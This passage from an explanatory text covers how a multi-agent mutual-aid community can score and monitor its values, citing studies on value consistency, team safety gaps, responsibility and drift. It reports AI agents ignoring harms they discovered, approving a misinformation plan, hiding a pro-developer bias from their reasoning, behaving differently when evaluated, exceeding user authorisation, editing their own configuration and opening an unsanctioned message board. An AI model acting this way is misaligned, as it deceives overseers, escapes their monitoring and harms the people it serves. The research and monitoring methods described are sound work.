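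Osman and d'Inverno answer that a checkable property can apply to an action itself, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. This meets much of the objection, but adding up such properties can bring the problem back. If the score counts the community's lies, one lie that prevents five others improves it. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself would still refuse to tell that lie. The community can respect this view by reporting every lie as a violation by the agent that told it, without offsetting it against any lies it prevented.

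Motives are harder to include in a score because, as Tzeng and Dignum note, different values can lead to the same behaviour. A volunteer may deliver shopping out of kindness or only to earn the right to ask for help, and the delivery looks the same in the record. If members also care about motives, the community should give its score a narrower name, such as "balance of help", instead of presenting it as a measure of solidarity.

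### Values that resist trade-offs

A weighted average also sets the rate at which a gain in one thing it combines makes up for a loss in another. In a community of 100, bringing four more members within the request limit raises the fairness score by 0.02. The score falls by the same amount if ten more members who had offered help have a request refused. Members might accept this rate, but they are less likely to accept one at which enough punctual deliveries make up for revealing somebody's diagnosis. Philosophers call values incommensurable if they have no common scale for such comparisons. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that judging values by their consequences eventually requires a common scale.

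A community can set a minimum score for each value before averaging. Suppose one arrangement scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.4 for privacy, while another scores 0.6 for both. The first has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.60, but only the second is acceptable if the community requires at least 0.5 on each value.

Thresholds also have drawbacks. With a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.49 fails even though it is almost the same as a passing score, and sometimes no available arrangement will meet every threshold. To set the thresholds, the community must also judge how much of one value to risk for the sake of another, although it has to do this only once and can do it openly.

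Publishing a separate score for each value avoids the need for a common scale. If one arrangement is at least as good on every value and better on one, members can prefer it without comparing fairness with privacy. Otherwise the scores cannot rank the arrangements, and members have to discuss the case. Even if their decision implies a rate of exchange between the values, it does not commit them to the same rate in every other case. They can also give reasons that a weight cannot express, such as a promise to a particular member. Since researchers have no agreed way to model conflicts between incommensurable values, as Tzeng and Dignum report, deliberation is the best method available for these cases.

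### Scores that become targets

A score can stop being valid once people have a reason to raise it. Many US school districts used scores based on pupils' test results to decide how to distribute resources and which teachers to keep. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated their scores and that teachers had an incentive to teach to the test instead of offering a broader curriculum. They treat such effects as part of validity (consequential validity), because using a measure can change what it measures.

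The mutual-aid app's fairness score would be easy to manipulate. Suppose the operator wants to raise it and adds 100 unused accounts to the 100 real members. The new accounts satisfy all three properties. They also lower the median number of deliveries, leaving, say, only ten real members within twice the median.

| Property | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the request limit | 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
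| Even workload | 0.3 | 60% | 55% |
| No refusal after offering help | 0.2 | 70% | 85% |
| Fairness score | | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The combined score rises although nobody is treated better. The separate figures at least show an odd pattern, with the workload figure falling while the other two rise. Several measures are therefore harder to manipulate than one, but a determined operator could learn to raise them all.

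The community can make manipulation less tempting by not attaching rewards to the score. It can also keep checking the score against evidence that nobody is trying to improve, such as private interviews with a random sample of members. If the score rises for months while the interview results stay the same, members should stop relying on it until they know why. These precautions won't rule out manipulation, and members may need to replace the score, as they would if their understanding of fairness changed. But without a score, an operator can claim to be fair even more easily.

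### Inferring values from conduct

A researcher can try to infer values from behaviour instead of defining a value and scoring behaviour against it. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when asked in general terms, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in specific situations.

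*Values in the Wild* bases its taxonomy on how Claude behaved in conversations. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended on more than facts. Another Claude model then labelled the values in each answer, including those Claude showed without naming. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "transparency" in 17.4%. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the labels they checked to be accurate.

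That figure shows that the labels suited the conversations, but not that Claude would act on the same values elsewhere. The researchers say that conversations alone can never fully determine underlying values. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user. Some of the values in the taxonomy may therefore reflect the users as much as the model. The researchers also warn that a Claude model may be inclined to find helpfulness in another Claude model's answers.

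Other studies compare what models say with what they do. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, wrote 4,941 scenarios in which someone wants advice. They asked a model which of ten basic human values, such as security or achievement, it would encourage in its advice. Then the model gave the advice, and a judge model identified the values in it. On a sample of 500 scenarios, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for agreement between the two sets of values, where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.3. When the models had to reason in writing before answering, agreement fell by about 0.04 in three of them and rose by 0.02 in the fourth.

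These results suggest that an assistant's description of its values is weak evidence of how it will behave, and that careful reasoning doesn't reliably make the description better evidence. But the scores probably exaggerate the inconsistency. When advice didn't mention a value, Rakshit and colleagues treated the model as neutral on it. A model that valued security but had no reason to mention it would therefore count as inconsistent. The judge model's labels also matched human labels less closely than two people's labels matched each other.

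The design of the test can matter even more. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from general questions and once from choices in specific dilemmas. It then measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. When one large Llama model had to choose a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weakest preferences no longer affected the ranking.

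When models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The same model can therefore seem consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the test allows. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should include indecision in their results instead of discarding it. In the mutual-aid community, an assistant that answers "it depends" when fairness conflicts with privacy may be giving the most accurate answer available.

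The community can judge an assistant's value consistency from its behaviour and the results, without knowing what it ultimately values. Inferred values are more useful for predicting what an assistant will do in situations that the record doesn't cover, and they can suggest where to look for hidden bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude models gave a lower probability of the "AI bubble" bursting when a user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the investment was in OpenAI. The models did not acknowledge this influence in their answers or written reasoning. The researchers could see it only by comparing questions that differed in that one detail.

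The community could use the same method on a test copy of its app by sending the assistants 200 pairs of requests that are identical except that one person is 30 and the other is 80. If the assistants accepted 150 requests from the younger people and 110 from the older ones (invented figures), that would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, even if every assistant said it valued fairness. The test would not show why this happened. The assistants might dislike helping older people, expect their requests to take longer or have some other reason. The members could still start correcting the difference before they knew the reason.

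## Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved system

The paired requests test each assistant separately. Even if every assistant passed, kept its norms and followed its written policy, the community could violate its declared values, because some harms depend on what several agents do together.

### Harms that no single agent causes

Some harms add up across agents. Suppose a norm lets each assistant ask the same volunteer for help once a week. If 20 assistants all ask Jordi, he gets 20 requests a week, but a monitor that checks each assistant separately finds no violation. Privacy can fail in a similar way. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses chains of agents in which each agent's output may reveal only a limited amount about the sensitive information it holds. The final output can still leak far more, because each agent reuses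 and transforms what it receives.

Other harms arise only when particular pieces of information are combined. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), each agent holds part of the information. For example, one agent's table matches customer numbers to names, and another's matches them to products. Neither table is sensitive alone, but someone who questions both agents can work out what a named person bought. In the mutual-aid community, one assistant might tell a volunteer that request 41 came from Marta, and another might mention that request 41 was for insulin. Rules that track information across agents would catch this only if someone had written a rule about that combination.

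*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking agents separately cannot guarantee a safe system. In its minimal example, one agent has capability *a*, another has capability *b*, and a forbidden outcome becomes possible only when both are present. Each agent passes a check on its own, but the pair fails. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. The proof does not show how often these combinations cause harm.

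Agents can also produce a poor result together by all making the same reasonable choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained, and server A had room for six and server B for two, so a good split would have completed eight. The agents then learned that A was working again after a failure. In all 24 runs with one Claude model, all nine agents chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle.

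The researchers also gave the agents numbers without saying what to do with them. When the numbers within a group differed, two other models spread their requests better and completed more jobs. The overall share of requests for each server barely changed, so statistics about the average agent would not have shown the improvement.

### One agent against a team of nine

In those cases, nobody had asked the agents to look after the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents an explicit safety goal for the whole system. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The safety goal was to treat at least 95% of the patients who have sepsis, and the business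 goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the safety goal required at least 27 treatments. Meeting it would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The business goal allowed only 14 treatments, enough for half of the patients with sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

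In one version, a single coding agent did all the work. In the other, a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each part to a different coding agent. All nine agents ran on the same model and shared the same files, but the coding agents could not message each other.

Some of the remedies the researchers planned to test added safety wording to the prompts, so they also ran a single agent with two extra sentences in its prompt saying it was responsible for the system's safety. The single-agent reference band is the range between the safety scores of the plain and safety-prompted single agents, widened to allow for statistical uncertainty. A remedy succeeds if it brings the team's safety score into this band.

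In the second software task, agents built a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90. The safety goal was at most 5% misinformation, and the business goal was at least five million views. These goals also conflicted, because misinformation attracted more views. Only 45 of the 90 articles were genuine, so a full list would contain at least 10% misinformation and miss the safety goal whatever its views.

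The table shows how many percentage points the team scored below the plain single agent. The safety score is the share of sepsis patients treated in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

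Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another.

In the third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted something unethical, such as a way round sanctions. On Opus 4.1, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did. On Opus 4.7, the teams' proposals were somewhat less ethical, and the other models showed smaller gaps. However, the comparison leaves out runs that produced no proposal. With prompts that put business first, this removed 124 of the 150 single-agent runs on Sonnet 4.6, and some of those may have been refusals.

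The tasks came from an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which based the clients' requests on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. On Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because refusals received the top ethics score and single agents refused more often. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for single agents.

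Shen and colleagues found that the gap almost disappeared for consulting and sepsis on the newer Opus 4.5, but stayed the same for news. Srinivasan and colleagues then found large sepsis gaps on the even newer Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Still, the mutual-aid community can't assume that a supplier's next model will behave better in a group.

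### How problems went unfixed

In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended to do them without considering ethics. When an agent objected to a proposal, the others often ignored it and then stopped emailing it. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though its own algorithm was more balanced.

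Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of every sepsis run and note whether any agent had done three things:

1. tested the complete program on real data
2. observed that it was failing patients
3. tried to fix the problem.

With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents did. Agents that observed the harm sometimes ignored it, argued it didn't need fixing, or said fixing it was somebody else's job. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility.

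They then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. On the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams across the five models. Among runs with similar testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference was only 3.9 points, so the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for 16%, which was just short of statistical significance.

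Because the researchers randomly assigned runs to a single agent or a team, the arrangement caused the gap. They did not assign testing or fixing, so the 84% is only an association. Some other feature of a run could have affected both the agents' behaviour and the score.

### Which remedies worked

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. The lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the document, a statement of the system's safety requirements, before dividing the work. The table shows average gains over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

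| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the news task, the combination closed only about two-thirds of the average gap. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help on either task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

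The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 76% of the lead's effect on the sepsis task but only 6% of the document's. The researchers infer that the document made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

### Is a single agent the right standard?

Srinivasan and colleagues chose the single agent as their standard because it has all the information and its developer has trained it to behave well. Comparing a system with it is a good way to find out whether dividing the work changes behaviour, but doesn't show which behaviour is right. A program that treats everyone would get a perfect safety score at $4,000 per patient. The lead and the document together raised the sepsis score above the single agent's, but the extra safety had a cost, and only the people affected can decide whether it was worth it.

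Even when a team behaves no worse than a single agent, both may behave poorly. Shen and colleagues found little difference between teams and single agents on GPT-4.1 because both scored low for ethics. The mutual-aid community should therefore first compare the group's behaviour with its declared values, then use a single agent to help find the cause of any failure.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Shen and colleagues found no general gap among the GPT models they tried. These results show that the problem can occur, but they don't show that it will occur in a community with assistants from several suppliers.

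### Agents that serve different people

The teams described so far shared one task, whereas each assistant in the mutual-aid community serves its own owner. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this situation with up to five models in 77 scenarios where several people needed the same limited resource. It compared three arrangements: a coordinator (one agent that served everyone), separate agents that could message each other, and separate agents that could not. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

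| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue of code changes before a release | Value of changes merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

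In a fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Larger groups left more of the work undone. With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. People show a similar effect, known as social loafing, which *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) attributes to diffusion of responsibility.

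Messages did not always help, because they could arrive too late. In the group bookings, the special request was sent to the agent that completed the booking in at least 94% of cases, but that agent could see it when it acted in only 47–67%. The software was partly at fault because it let an agent finish before it had received its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5% succeeded with no changes, and 73.1% succeeded when the booking was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a lead agent complete the booking made almost no difference, although a lead had helped with the computing budget.

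At the clinic, better instructions alone raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call.

A coordinator would therefore not always be the best choice for the mutual-aid community, and it would weaken privacy because it would have to see everyone's requests. The community could instead use a coordinator in a simulation with invented members, to estimate how much worse its assistants do when they work separately.

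### When several agents could have prevented a harm

After a harm, members will want to know who was responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, hold an agent responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Two invented cases show what follows from this definition:

- **Medicine:** either Ana or Jordi could have collected a neighbour's medicine, and neither did. Each could have prevented the harm alone, so both are responsible. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility.
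- **Wheelchair:** lifting a neighbour's wheelchair takes two people, and both Ana and Jordi stayed at home. Neither could have guaranteed the lift alone, so neither is responsible. This is a responsibility gap.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that the order of decisions can change who is responsible for a failure. In its example, a dance team of one woman and two men must present a woman and a man in the same colour, and each dancer owns costumes in three colours. If all three choose at once and neither man matches the woman, nobody is responsible. If the woman chooses first, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If she chooses last, she could always have matched one of them, so only she is responsible.

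Having agents decide in order doesn't always close the gap. If Ana declines to lift the wheelchair before Jordi decides, the gap remains, because Jordi can no longer help and Ana could not have been sure that he would. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a set of decision rules for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general.

Naumov and Tao prove that when agents decide in turn and know all earlier decisions, a procedure can rule out diffusion of responsibility only if every possible sequence of decisions reaches a point where one agent can choose any outcome alone. The proof doesn't cover a secret majority vote, which does avoid diffusion. But with three or more voters, it does so by creating a responsibility gap, because no single voter can guarantee the outcome.

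Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this theorem concerns a different kind of diffusion of responsibility from the one in the team experiments, although it seems to explain why a safety lead worked. Naumov and Tao ask who could have prevented an outcome, whereas the experiments measured whether agents that would act when alone fail to act in a group. A lead can make action more likely even if other coders could still have fixed the problem themselves.

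The formal definition also ignores what agents knew. If Jordi never received the request for medicine, most members would not blame him. It is more useful for the community to assign a duty in advance, such as making Ana responsible for finding a replacement whenever nobody accepts a request for medicine. If a software assistant has the duty, its owner or supplier would have to answer for it.

### A claim that accountability becomes impossible

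Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility among individuals in an acceptable way. They set four conditions:

- **Attributability:** an agent has a share of responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** an agent's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew.
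- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence each other, such as when a doctor acts on a program's advice and reports the results back to it. It defines an AI agent's autonomy as the proportion of its actions that its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop.

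Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, no agent in the loop can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − *A*. Each agent's share of responsibility is then at most 1 − *A*, so the shares of *n* agents add up to at most *n* × (1 − *A*), which is below 1 whenever *A* > 1 − 1/*n*. With three agents and *A* = 0.7, each share is at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

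The proof assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own, that agents can foresee an outcome exactly when they affect it, and that the loop settles into a stable state. Real assistants may not fit these assumptions, but there are more basic problems.

Rare harms can make the four conditions impossible to meet together, even without any AI. Suppose Jordi drives carelessly, with a 10% chance of an accident, and has one. Foreseeability limits his share to 0.1, and nobody else affected the outcome, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Yet the theorem is supposed to show that the conditions conflict only in loops with highly autonomous AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold assumes that the foreseeability limits add up to at least 1, which is false here.

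Common outcomes cause the opposite problem. The limit of 1 − *A* comes from a bound on how much an agent's information reveals about the outcome, but an agent without useful information can still be confident about something that nearly always happens. If deliveries are late 95% of the time, everyone can foresee a late delivery with a probability of about 0.95, even if *A* is 0.7.

The threshold also rises with the size of the smallest loop, from 0.5 for two agents to 0.9 for ten, because more agents can take a share. In this model, larger loops make accountability easier, whereas in *Worse Together* larger groups left more agents inactive. Tibebu and Shemtaga's simulations of 3,000 artificial systems matched the theorem, but they say the simulations test only the model's internal consistency.

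The community should not use this threshold to decide whether it can hold anyone accountable. It can also reject completeness, the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, for example, courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm.

### What to measure in the whole system

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying several agents test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends testing the agents in their real arrangement over many rounds, because failures caused by interaction often take time to develop.

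In the mutual-aid community, a monitor should measure some things for each recipient. It should count all the requests that reach each volunteer and check what each recipient could learn about a member by combining messages from every assistant. Averages are not enough, so it should also record how often many assistants approach the same volunteer while other volunteers are free. It should include any channels that the agents open themselves, since a 2026 investigation found that agents at OpenAI had used an unsanctioned message board.

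The community also needs to know what happens when something goes wrong. It could plant 100 dangerous requests in a test copy of the app, such as one for a medicine that conflicts with a known allergy, and count how many get through each stage. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | One assistant | Group of assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Some assistant checked the whole request | 90 | 85 |
| Some assistant noticed the danger | 85 | 75 |
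| Some assistant stopped the delivery or alerted a person | 80 | 25 |

Here the group notices most of the dangers but acts on only a third of those it notices, so more checking would help little. It would be better to first name one assistant or person who must respond to every warning and can stop a delivery. The community should then repeat the test, because several sensible remedies failed in the experiments.

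## Tracking compliance and value scores over time

A test with planted requests measures how the community behaves in the week of the test. If the group stops 25 of 100 dangerous deliveries in March, that figure doesn't show whether it would have stopped 60 in January. Repeated measurements show whether behaviour is changing and roughly when the change began, which helps members find the cause. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two further reasons to keep measuring after release. An AI system can respond differently to the same input, so one trial may miss behaviour that another would reveal. Some models also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

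### Why a score moves

A score can change because of new members, updated assistants, a shift in the mix of tasks, or the community's revision of a norm, which changes what counts as a violation. A dated log of these events makes it easier to identify why a score changed.

A change in the mix of deliveries can make the average worse even if nothing else changes. If 1% of shopping deliveries and 4% of medicine deliveries are late (invented figures), the overall late rate rises when medicine deliveries make up a larger share.

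| | Late | Share of deliveries in January | Share in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Medicine | 4% | 10% | 50% |
| All deliveries | | 1.3% late | 2.5% late |

The overall rate nearly doubles, although neither kind of delivery has become less punctual. It can rise even if both kinds improve. If the February rates were 0.8% and 3.5%, the overall rate would still be 2.15%. Applying January's mix to those rates gives 1.07%, an improvement on 1.3%. The community should publish both the overall and the adjusted rate, because more people are still waiting for late medicine than before.

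Real shifts can be far larger. Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents can post. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of Moltbook posts on 9 February 2026 belonged to a single token-trading scheme. An average score over all posts that day would have mostly measured that scheme.

### Evidence of drift in deployed agents

Feng and colleagues also measured drift, a gradual, unplanned change in behaviour. They followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and used a language model to score how similar in meaning each agent's posts and comments were to its self-description. Among agents active for at least seven days, average similarity fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. The later figure includes content from the earlier days, so the newest posts probably scored below 0.476.

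However, when the researchers paired content with randomly chosen descriptions, the median similarity was 0.49. Most agents' posts were therefore hardly related to their descriptions even at the start. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) similarly found that 97.9% of Moltbook agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. This is a mismatch between declaration and behaviour, but not evidence of drift.

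Some drift comes from edits to an agent's configuration file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research which found that a Moltbook agent's behaviour depends mainly on this file and much less on how other agents respond to it. Agents with permission to edit the file have changed their own personalities, and some became hostile. The mutual-aid community should therefore record every edit to an assistant's configuration, including edits the assistant makes itself.

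Drift can also happen within one conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions, and that one corrective exchange restored it. The main results come from one session, and two others were used as a check. Still, the community could compare violation rates early and late in long conversations with little effort.

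Evidence about how quickly drift develops is weaker. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions in a simulation. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested a drift detector on 100 prompts that its developers wrote, and they had not yet run a long-term study on real users' records. The community can't rely on this research for an expected rate of drift, so it needs to measure its own starting level.

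### What a sample without violations proves

If a proportion *p* of messages violate a norm, the chance of finding no violations in *n* independent random messages is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, and it is close to 3/*n*:

- None in 100 messages: the rate could be as high as 3%.
- None in 1,000: up to 0.3%.
- None in 10,000: up to 0.03%.

If members' assistants send 200,000 messages a month, a rate of 0.03% means 60 leaks a month. Finding one violation in the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 0.05%. These limits assume that the checker detects every violation in the messages it checks. If it caught only half, the limits would double.

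The limits also depend on how the community samples messages. If it picks individual messages at random from the whole month, the calculation holds for that month even when a few assistants cause all the leaks. The calculation fails if the community picks 100 assistants and reads 100 messages from each. In the worst case, each assistant either always leaks or never does. The 10,000 messages then contain no more information than one message from each assistant, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

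Repeating a test has the same weakness. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each task four times to see whether agents would exceed what the user had authorised. On tasks where agents did so at least once, they did so in about 83–86% of runs. If the community runs 2,500 test requests four times each and finds no violations, it has 10,000 results, but the safer upper limit on the violation rate is 3/2,500, or 0.12%.

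Even a perfect random sample covers only the period it came from, so when a supplier updates some of the assistants, the community should start a new count for those assistants.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

A community that checks messages every day needs a rule for deciding when a rise is more than chance. An alarm that sounds only on very bad days will miss a moderate rise that lasts. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several days:

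new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's rate − reference level)

The reference level usually lies between the rate members tolerate and the rate they want to detect. If those rates are 1% and 2%, the reference level could be 1.5%. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold, here 2 percentage points.

| Day | Violation rate | Rate minus 1.5% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | −0.4 | 0 |
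| 2 | 0.9% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.4% | +0.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.1% | +0.6 | 2.2: alarm |

The alarm sounds on day five, although no single day was above 2.4%. The sum never goes below zero, because a negative sum from good days could hide a later problem. Without that floor, the sum on day five would be only 1.2.

For a value score, where a fall is bad, the community would add up how far each day's score is below the reference level. In either case, it should not keep resetting the reference level to match recent results, because a slow enough decline would then never trigger the alarm.

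### False alarms and delay

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The table shows the averages for a community that checks 100 independent messages a day, with the same reference level.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms if the true rate stays at 1% | Time to detect a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 23 days | 4 days |
| 4 points | 126 days | 7.5 days |

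Doubling the threshold makes false alarms more than five times rarer but delays detection by another three or four days. Checking more messages works better. With 1,000 messages a day and a threshold of 2 points, the same calculation gives less than one false alarm in a thousand years, and the alarm still detects a rise to 2% in four or five days. In practice, false alarms would be more common, because the underlying rate also varies with weekends, holidays and bad weather.

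The right threshold depends on the harm. If people are returning borrowed chairs late, members could tolerate taking a week to notice, but late medicine justifies a lower threshold, even though that means more false alarms. For a leaked diagnosis, one confirmed case is reason enough to investigate, even if the sum is below the threshold.

### What an alarm should change

After an alarm, the first explanation to rule out is a change in the measure itself. The community can keep a fixed set of old records and rerun its judge model on them. If the verdicts have changed, the judge has changed, and the rise that triggered the alarm may not be real.

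If the rise is real, members can sort recent cases by whether they kept the norm and whether they turned out well.

| | Kept the norm | Broke the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | Nothing needs to change | The norm may be too strict, as when Jordi went back for the right tablets |
| **Bad outcome** | The norm may be too weak or badly aimed, as when the app refused Marta | The agents or the sanctions need attention |

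When agents broke the norm and the outcome was bad, comparing suppliers and dates can show whether one update is responsible. If so, the remedy is to reverse or correct that update. A heavier sanction makes sense only for agents that understand the norm and judge that breaking it is worth the penalty. It would do little about an assistant that does not recognise "can't have sugar" as a health detail.

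### Revising a norm from the record

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) automate the revision of norms in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their earlier method for revising sanctions required knowledge of agents' preferences, but this one needs only a record of each agent's behaviour, labelled by whether it helped or harmed the system's objectives.

They tested it on a simulated highway. A typical norm forbids cars to exceed 70 km/h from the second kilometre until the seventh. A journey counted as good if the vehicle's emissions stayed below a limit and it covered ten kilometres in under 450 seconds. The revision program received the labels but not the reasons for them, so it had to find a speed rule that separated good journeys from bad ones. It could change a norm in three ways:

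- **Weakening** forbids less, for example by raising the speed limit or ending it sooner.
- **Strengthening** forbids more, for example by lowering the limit or applying it to trucks as well as cars.
- **Alteration** can do both at once, such as lowering the limit but ending it sooner.

The program generates many candidate norms and keeps the most accurate one. Accuracy is the share of journeys the norm classifies correctly, allowing good ones and forbidding bad ones. Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles, each with a randomly chosen speed norm. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norms.

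| Norm | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 54% |
| Weakened | 56% |
| Strengthened | 75% |
| Altered | 78% |

The original norms were easy to improve on. About 53% of journeys were good, so a norm that forbade nothing would have been about 53% accurate. Most of the original norms were too weak, so weakening them barely helped.

The gains were much smaller on new data. On journeys from separate simulations with no norm in force, the revised norms were 59% accurate and the originals 50%. The revised norms had partly overfitted the traffic data used to revise them. The experiments measured how well norms sorted recorded journeys, but did not test whether traffic improved once drivers had to follow them.

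A record made under a bad norm can lead a program to revise the norm in the wrong direction. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so strict that it causes a traffic jam. Because every journey is compliant but bad, the program can only make the limit stricter, when it should relax it. The mutual-aid app has a similar problem. It blocks every request above the 125% limit, so the record contains none, and a program can't learn from it whether allowing them would do harm. To find out, the community would have to relax the limit for a trial period.

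The method also needs a separate label for each agent's behaviour. It is easy to label whether one delivery was late, but an even workload is a property of the whole group. Members should therefore treat a program's proposal as a suggestion and test it on later records before they vote.

### Drift or a change of mind

A score can also fall because members no longer want what it measures. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of value change, each of which would require a different update to the community's value taxonomy.

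| Change | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, in response to environmental problems | Add a value |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Health, once people living near wind turbines suffered from the noise | Add it to this community's values |
| Priorities change | Car designers pay more attention to the safety of cyclists and pedestrians | The importances |
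| The meaning changes | Privacy comes to concern data more than physical space | The branches under the value |
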